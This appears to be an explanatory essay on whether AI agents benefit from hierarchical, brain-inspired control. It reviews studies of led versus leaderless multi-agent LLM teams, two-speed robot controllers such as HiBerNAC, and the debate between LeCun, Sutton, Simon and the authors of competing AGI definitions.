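Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are fairly independent. One sub-agent can read a company's filings while a second follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations. Crafting an item takes a few steps that must be done in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the item. A team with a leader assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, even though the recipe took a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory. On the sixth set, which involved typing computer commands, a leader lowered the success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 percent.

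Even on financial analysis, teams got most of the gain without a leader. Debating teams did nearly as well as led ones, and teams whose members never communicated improved on the single agent's score by 57 percent, compared with 81 percent for led teams. Led teams contradicted themselves less often and left out fewer relevant facts, so the leader seems to have helped partly by checking the others' work, and checking helped in MAP too.

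The study is less clear about computation. Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. That is hard to reconcile with their report that led teams averaged 27.7 turns to a single agent's 7.2, and achieved less than a third as many successes per token. If the led teams did use more computation, their failures look worse, because they did badly even with the extra computation. Their success on financial analysis also becomes harder to interpret, because some of it may come from that extra computation.

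If a single agent solves a task 40 percent of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). A team of three agents that solves the task 70 percent of the time does far better than one agent making a single attempt, but worse than one agent given three attempts and a reliable way to recognise the right answer.

*PACE* (2026) reviews several studies from that year that control for this more carefully. In one, Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models over 5,500 runs and found that debating teams often did no better than a majority vote among separate answers when both could generate the same amount of text. In another, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model matched or beat debate in 93 percent of settings. Most of this work tests debate among equals, so it is stronger evidence against teams in general than against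 leaders.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with several kinds of team on questions that require combining a number of facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, the single agents did at least as well in three families of models. The paper explains this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything in an agent's context and M is a message written from that context, then:

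I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

The message to the next agent can't carry more information about the answer than the context did, and it will usually carry less. But a model may fail to use information it has. The models in Wang and Sun's experiment often gave outdated values even when the current one was in their input. A short, accurate message could help a model like that, despite containing less information.

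A fair test therefore has to give the single agent something useful to do with the extra budget. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, a pilot study from August 2026, has a sensible design for this. It compares a lead-agent system for tax cases with an ordinary single agent and with a second single agent that has fuller instructions, more examples and more room for intermediate work. The researchers tune this second agent until its token use is within 10 percent of the team's. If the team still does better, a larger token budget is unlikely to be the reason.

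Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. If so, teams should become less useful as models improve. This is plausible, but the evidence for the threshold is weak. The estimated effect was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for their data coming from only six sets of tasks. The threshold also doesn't explain why leaders hurt performance on the command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded well below 45 percent of the time. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

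Researchers disagree on whether the best model should lead. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a lead agent with 8 billion parameters that reasoned before acting scored about 23 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, whether its sub-agents had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion parameters. This suggests the leader's reasoning matters most. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models for web research, teams with strong sub-agents did better than teams with strong leaders. The first study used small models and the second used commercial ones, which might account for the difference.

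Neuroscience had almost no influence on this work. A lead agent does resemble the top of a control hierarchy, since its goals are more abstract and it directs the other agents, but Kim and colleagues took their ideas from research on human teams. They tested a design choice and did not call it brain-like.

### Why a robot may need two speeds

Most text tasks stay the same while a model thinks, but a cup that slips out of a robot's hand falls about 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second.

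Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, one pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the controllers in the robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. If a pass takes 200 milliseconds, something else has to supply the ten targets that fall due before the model finishes.

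That something doesn't have to be a second network, because many robots use action chunking, in which the model produces half a second to two seconds of movement at once and works on the next chunk while the arm carries out the first. During a chunk, the arm can't respond to new camera images. These single-policy robots still have levels of a kind, because the model sends positions to a simple motor controller that calculates the forces up to a thousand times a second. Speed limits are therefore a strong reason to put a fast loop under a slow one, but a weak reason for the slow one to plan in subgoals.

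Hi Robot, a 2025 system from the company Physical Intelligence, does use subgoals. Its upper model takes camera images and a request, such as making a sandwich without tomato, and writes a short command like "pick up the bread". A lower policy turns the command into arm movements. The upper model runs again about once a second, or as soon as the user says something, so a person can correct the robot in the middle of a task. The two-level system followed instructions better than a single-level policy trained on the same artificial instructions, which is good evidence that the gain didn't come from the training data alone. But the two-level system also had a second large network, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hierarchy itself caused the gain.

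Planners can also direct skills that engineers prepared in advance. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among such skills on two physical robots, one that handled objects indoors and one for agriculture. The paper's subtitle, "Flexible but still Fragile", describes the method fairly.

The nervous system faces a similar speed problem. Zhang and Deng point out that a spinal reflex starts to correct a stretched muscle within about 30 milliseconds, and that a slipping object triggers a tighter grip within about 75, sooner than any correction based on sight. They propose giving robots a fast visual pathway used only for movement, and a small predictor, modelled on the cerebellum, that forecasts the result of each command. They present these ideas as hypotheses. Unlike most comparisons between robots and brains, the ideas are specific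 enough that an engineer could build the same robot with and without the predictor and measure the difference.

### What the brain adds to HiBerNAC

*HiBerNAC* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot controller that uses more brain analogies than most. It has a Prefrontal Planner, a Hippocampus Module that stores past tasks, an Inspection Agent modelled on the cerebellum and its error signals, and a fast policy that the developers compare to the spinal cord. They say the names are metaphors, not claims about biology.

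A small network scores each task's complexity from 0 to 1. Tasks below 0.3 go straight to the fast policy, those from 0.3 to 0.7 prompt a search of the system's memory for something similar, and those above 0.7 use the whole set of agents. For "find and fetch the apple", the planner might produce the steps "scan environment", "locate apple" and "grasp object". A scheduler breaks these into simpler movements, and the fast policy carries them out. The Inspection Agent compares progress with the plan and can trigger a new one. The planner is meant to run once every 100 seconds, the memory once every 10 seconds and the fast policy 100 times a second.

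The fast policy is an existing model called RDT, which was also the strongest of the four systems that the developers compared with HiBerNAC. That makes the comparison more useful than most, because it shows roughly what the upper levels add to a policy that is already there:

| Simulated task | RDT alone | HiBerNAC |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physical | 100% | 100% |
| Visual | 74% | 70% |
| Semantic | 76% | 76.5% |
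| Correcting an error | 1.5% | 8% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 7% | 25.5% |
| Combining several kinds of input | 32% | 48% |
| Long task 1 | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| Long task 2 | 74% | 76% |

The extra levels made no real difference on simple tasks and helped most when conditions were unfamiliar. But HiBerNAC and RDT differ in much more than hierarchy. HiBerNAC's planner is a language model with 540 billion parameters, while RDT has about one billion. The developers also trained some of HiBerNAC's connecting parts but used RDT off the shelf, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the rival systems could improve them substantially. All the tests were in simulation.

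All four rival systems have exactly the same scores and margins of error on the visual task as on the second long task. The paper doesn't explain this, and a copying mistake seems more likely than coincidence. Its abstract also says that earlier models consistently failed on the tasks where HiBerNAC scored 8 to 48 percent, although RDT scored 32 percent on one of them.

The ablations support some of the design. Removing the Inspection Agent cut success at correcting errors from 7.5 to 2 percent, and removing the memory cut success in unfamiliar conditions from 25.5 to 18 percent. The developers' table shows a larger drop in unfamiliar conditions, to 14.5 percent, when they removed the scheduler and made the parts run in step, although they say that memory had the largest effect there. On the long tasks, the system without its memory succeeded 68.5 percent of the time, compared with an average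 of about 72 percent for RDT with no hierarchy added.

These experiments show that a robot can benefit from a memory, a checker and parts that run at different speeds. Engineers had good reasons to use all three before anyone named them after the hippocampus or the cerebellum, and the names don't affect the results. The developers say the brain directly suggested three of their decisions: the way stored memories fade, the Inspection Agent's feedback about errors, and running the parts at different speeds. But the ablations only remove parts, and don't replace them with less brain-like parts that do the same job. To find out whether fading memories are worth copying, for example, the developers would need to replace the Hippocampus Module with an ordinary log of past attempts and see whether the robot did any worse.

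## Does general intelligence require brain-like control?

The claim that general intelligence requires brain-like control implies that no amount of training could make a machine generally intelligent without it. An engineer can model a checker or a memory on the brain without accepting that claim. The usual argument for the claim gives good reason to think that a general agent must be able to hold goals, switch between them and override habits, but much less reason to think that it must do these things the way a brain does.

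### From function to structure

The argument has five steps:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. Damage to the brain's control systems makes people's behaviour less flexible.
3. Human intelligence therefore depends on the functions of those systems, such as holding a goal and switching rules.
4. Any general agent has to be flexible too, so it needs the same functions.
5. It therefore needs a similar structure.

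Patients who get stuck on an old rule or can't finish a set of errands are good evidence for the second step. But it isn't obvious that they have lost general intelligence. In a Microsoft Research podcast, the neuroscientist Ida Momennejad, who helped build MAP, points out that people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex may do as well as ever on an IQ test and still have trouble keeping a job or a relationship. Whether these patients have lost some general intelligence depends on whether it is just what an IQ test measures or also includes the ability to run one's own life.

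Damage also shows only what one particular design depends on. A drip coffee maker without its paper filter fills the cup with grounds, but an espresso machine uses a metal basket instead, and Turkish coffee needs no filter because the grounds sink. Extending the argument from the brain to all machines requires showing that every general agent faces the same job and that only brain-like control could do it.

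The fourth step is fairly safe. An agent with many goals will sometimes have to act differently in situations that look the same, as Botvinick and Plaut's network did after stirring a cup of brown liquid. To tell these situations apart, it must use information stored internally or in its notes, which is nearly the definition of cognitive control.

The fifth step needs more support. If an agent can observe everything relevant to its task, a flat policy can earn as much reward as any hierarchy. A single network can also learn to remember what it can't currently observe, so a flat general agent is possible in principle. It might still be impossible to train one with a realistic amount of experience and computation, but that is a claim about learning, and evidence from brain damage doesn't bear on it.

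In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer could recover from the agent's choices. The proof assumes an idealised environment that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't establish which part of the agent must hold the model. A comparable necessity proof about control hierarchies would settle the fifth step.

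Proponents often assume without argument that performing the brain's functions requires a similar structure. Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, criticise earlier work for copying the brain's structure without capturing its functions. Yet they match each weakness of current AI to the brain regions that handle the relevant function in people, such as weak multi-step reasoning to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, and propose their own modular architecture. Knowing which regions perform a function in people doesn't establish that a machine needs counterparts to them.

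### A prefrontal cortex for AI

In 2020, Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio published a short review called *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*. They observed that many of AI's weaknesses at the time, such as reasoning, learning rules and abstract planning, were in abilities that the prefrontal cortex supports in people. They suggested that these abilities help people cope with unfamiliar situations, and that AI researchers could borrow the principles behind them. This claim is weaker than the title, because the prefrontal cortex could be a good source of ideas even if a machine could acquire the same abilities through training alone.

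Russin's later work makes that possibility look more likely. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), which he co-wrote, discusses in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from recent examples without any lasting change to a system's connections. It argues that in people, this ability shares neural mechanisms with the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, and that the prefrontal cortex is important for both. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is indirect. Language models acquire in-context learning from training, with no added prefrontal module, so if the paper is right about people, part of what the prefrontal cortex contributes may be learnable.

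*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) still cites the 2020 review to explain why models struggle to plan and to sustain complex tasks. Donoso proposes keeping existing architectures and training them partly on recordings of human brain activity. Such recordings are scarce and expensive, so Donoso would use them only for a few valuable steps, such as providing rewards or guiding a model's reasoning. The proposal is entirely theoretical so far, but it shows that one can believe AI lacks prefrontal control without wanting to build an artificial prefrontal cortex.

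*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that language models' limits are architectural, so neither greater scale nor further training can produce general intelligence. It says these models lack abilities such as goal-directed behaviour and long-term planning. The long tasks that models now complete count against this claim, although companies publish too little about their best models to rule out changes in architecture.

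Momennejad doubts that one system trained end to end could solve every new problem, and would rather combine separate skills like Lego pieces. Her reason is partly that the brain "didn't evolve in a lump" and that different species acquired different parts to solve different problems. She also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

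The theorem doesn't help her case much. The average includes worlds with no regularities, which no agent will ever face. The theorem also applies equally to brains, modular systems and single networks, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Momennejad doesn't say that a machine has to be human-like in every way. *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* (Momennejad, 2022) notes that researchers use terms like "human-like" inconsistently. In the podcast, she reserves the word for systems that make the same kinds of mistakes as people and find the same things hard, and she isn't sure we would always want such systems. MAP implemented her ideas with separate roles, but she also said she hoped to train smaller models on the process of reasoning as well as its results, which would move some of the work from the designer to the training.

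### LeCun's configurator

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more detailed proposal in 2022. He started from the observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems needed millions of examples and practice runs. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he thinks people may learn faster because of their world models, which predict what will happen next and how a person's actions would change it.

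LeCun's agent has six modules. Five of them perceive the world, predict it, propose actions, store recent information and score how bad each predicted outcome would be. The sixth, the configurator, provides executive control. It prepares the others for each task, possibly by adjusting their parameters, so that perception picks out what matters. Goals bias pathways in much the same way in Miller and Cohen's theory.

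The agent would plan on at least two levels. If it were making crêpes, planning would work roughly like this:

1. The upper level makes broad, long-range predictions. It searches for abstract steps that lead to the lowest predicted cost, such as mixing the batter and then frying it.
2. Each abstract step sets a condition for the lower level to meet, such as "the ingredients are mixed". The condition works as a subgoal.
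3. The lower level makes detailed, short-range predictions and searches for movements that meet the condition.
4. The agent makes the first movement, observes the result and plans again.

This planner is hierarchical in all three senses, since its upper level is more abstract, looks further ahead and constrains the lower one.

Researchers have since built working versions of parts of LeCun's 2022 proposal. *VJEPA* (2026) describes several systems that plan using learned, abstract representations of the world instead of predicted images. *H-JEPA* (2026) adds levels, each predicting further ahead and more abstractly than the one below. Its hierarchical planning beat single-level planning while using a fraction of the computation during planning, so extra computation at that stage can't explain the gain. This is good evidence for the usefulness claim, but not for the configurator, the part most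 like cognitive control. The proposal left open how to build or train that module.

### The case against building it in

Richard Sutton, who helped invent options, is also the best-known critic of building human structure into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that for 70 years AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while, until a simpler method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves defeated those based on human understanding of the game. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should stop building in what they know about the world and supply only general methods for discovering it, chiefly search and learning.

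Sutton's argument is a serious warning against hand-designing a prefrontal cortex for an agent. But it generalises from a few cases he chose, and some human design survived in all of them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had designed successful image-recognition networks to detect an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's essay mentions this feature as one of the few that modern vision systems kept. Perhaps built-in structure lasts if it is simple and applies very widely. A slow level above a fast one might meet both conditions, but six modules named after brain regions probably wouldn't.

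A neuroscientist could also object that Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", whereas brain research measures how people actually think. The distinction is fair, but the measurements have been hard to interpret. An engineer who copied the frontal hierarchy that Koechlin proposed in 2003 would have placed top-level control at the front of the frontal cortex. By 2018, Badre and Nee had proposed that the centre of control was in the middle of the frontal cortex.

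The brain may also be evidence for Sutton's view. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, ask whether the brain learns by a kind of brute-force fitting to huge amounts of experience, as artificial networks do. If it does, copying the brain would mean copying how it learns, and its internal organisation would matter less.

Sutton doesn't object to hierarchy itself. In 2022, he published the Alberta Plan, an AI research programme, with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. One of its later steps is a cycle called STOMP, for subtask, option, model and planning. The agent picks a feature of its experience to bring about, learns an option that brings it about, learns to predict the option's effects, and uses those predictions to plan. In 2025, Sutton presented a broader design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which the agent keeps making and testing new options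 throughout its life. OaK was a plan, not a working agent, and Sutton acknowledged that it relies on learning methods that don't yet work well enough.

The dispute is therefore mostly about who should supply the hierarchy:

| Design | What people build in | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | The roles and their instructions | Nothing new, since it relies on an already trained language model |
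| LeCun's agent | The modules, the number of levels and some basic costs | What each level represents and predicts |
| Sutton's OaK | A procedure for making subtasks, options and models | The subtasks and options themselves |
| A language model with tools | A general network, its training and its tools | Any use of subgoals |

Sutton and LeCun both expect a capable agent to plan at a more abstract level than single movements. If they are right, hierarchy may be very common in general agents, even if designers build in little of it.

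### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, gave a reason to expect hierarchy almost everywhere. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Phone calls keep interrupting them, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when put down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten pieces into a larger one, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch.

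Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. The average number of attempts needed to add n parts in a row without an interruption is:

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.01

For Tempus, n is 1,000, so each watch takes about 2.3 million attempts. Hora needs 111 assemblies of ten parts, at about 10.6 attempts per assembly, or roughly 1,170 in total. Tempus therefore does about 2,000 times as much work, though Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000. Simon argued that evolution faces a similar problem, so complex organisms are likely to consist of stable parts within parts.

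If Simon is right, we should expect brains to be modular whether or not modules make them intelligent, because modular brains are the ones that had time to evolve. That weakens the case for inferring from brains that intelligent machines must be modular too. Machines don't have to evolve in the same way, and training doesn't usually lose unfinished work as Tempus does, because each update leaves most of a network's earlier progress in place and engineers save copies. Stable subassemblies are a good solution to Tempus's problem, but a clamp that held every part he had already added would also work. With the clamp, he would need only about 1,010 attempts per watch, fewer than Hora.

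Simon's argument applies better to what an agent does than to how it is built. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries. If it can check and save its work every ten steps, it only has to redo the last few steps after a mistake. Long tasks therefore favour subgoals with lasting results, like a finished chapter or a tested piece of software. The agent needs these save points more than it needs a separate control module. Simon used "hierarchy" broadly for systems made of smaller systems, whether or not the upper ones control the lower ones.

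### Limits that machines may not share

Some features of human control, such as the configurator in LeCun's theory, may be solutions to specifically human problems. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* quotes his hypothesis that people have only one world-model engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and reconfigure it for each task. In *Yann LeCun on GI and much ballyhooed "consciousness"*, a forum post that reproduces his remarks, the engine simulates wind and water when a person is sailing and pieces of wood when they are building a table. The configurator switches it between tasks. LeCun has suggested that a brain large enough to hold many separate world models wouldn't need a configurator.

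A machine might have room for many separate models, but then what it learned about weight and balance on the boat wouldn't carry over to the table. The trade-off between sharing knowledge and doing several things at once applies to artificial networks too, so a machine that shares one model across tasks may still need something like a configurator.

A clearer difference is that a person has only one body, and so has to decide whether to grind the beans or answer the door. A software agent can often run two copies of itself and do two jobs without switching between them. But if both copies are spending the same $60 or moving the same robot arm, the system still needs control to settle conflicts between them.

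Because neurons are slow, the brain works better with quick reflexes beneath slower deliberation. Computer chips are far faster than neurons, but large networks can still be too slow to control a robot's arm, so robots benefit from the same two-speed design. Agents that only write reports usually don't need it.

Energy is the least clear case. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which may be one reason people are sparing with mental effort. Wack (2026) argues that energy limits shaped the architecture of mammal brains, and that human neurons use less energy on local processing, leaving more for long-range connections. A data centre has vastly more power, but Wack points out that the energy needed to move information also constrains AI, so designers may have their own reasons to keep most communication local. That would favour separate parts with limited links between them, but it wouldn't require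 any part to control the others.

Other reasons for control come from the environment rather than the body. Rewards arrive late, important facts often cannot be observed directly, and the usual response is sometimes wrong. Any agent that acts on its own, whether biological or artificial, will face these problems.

### When the definition decides

Whether general intelligence requires control also depends on what "general intelligence" means. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that one of the first books on artificial general intelligence (AGI) said such a system must have a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control". On that definition, an agent without self-control is not generally intelligent however many problems it solves, and no experiment could show otherwise. Qureshi and colleagues similarly count physical grounding and self-awareness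 as core parts of general intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by performance. An AGI has to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult on tests adapted from human psychology. Ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

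Control has no category of its own in this scheme. Planning and the card-sorting test of rule switching are each worth 1 percent. GPT-5 got the point for planning but not for card sorting. An agent that failed both tests and passed everything else would score 98 percent, although it might be useless for any job that changed halfway through. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a crucial weakness, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

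They base their categories on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy. Unlike the hierarchies in control theories, this one groups abilities by how people's test scores vary together, and it doesn't imply that one part of the mind directs another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists didn't develop the theory to judge AI, so researchers should disclose how they chose to adapt and weight the tests for AI. It also objects that the definition doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough. That matters here because following a goal a user has just typed requires much less control than choosing a goal and keeping to it for a month.

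Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give control a much larger role. Executive functions are one of the ten faculties they list, and include maintaining goals, planning, resisting habits and switching tasks. They propose comparing an AI system's score on each faculty with those of a broad sample of adults. In their view, a system that lags behind people on any of the ten can't match the generality of human intelligence. This makes executive functions necessary for that generality by definition.

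The paper doesn't require a system to have the brain's structure, because its tests score what the system does, not how it does it. It also says that some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines. Botvinick, one of its authors, had earlier worked on both a network that made coffee without a built-in hierarchy and a theory of how the brain might use options. Systems with or without a built-in hierarchy could pass these tests.

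The two scoring schemes could still disagree about the same agent. Suppose an agent remembers last week's meeting by searching its saved notes. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, so the notes could count as part of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion" that hides a missing ability. They have practical reasons to object, since searching notes and rereading long contexts can be slow, costly and unreliable. But a strict rule against workarounds would penalise a machine for solving a human problem differently from people.

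*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging machines by how quickly and efficiently they learn important new tasks, rather than against human intelligence, which it describes as a collection of specialised skills shaped by evolution. Experiments could then test whether hierarchy helps. If a two-level kitchen robot learned to make coffee much faster than a one-level robot, it would score far better, but whether the slower robot counted as intelligent would depend on the threshold chosen.
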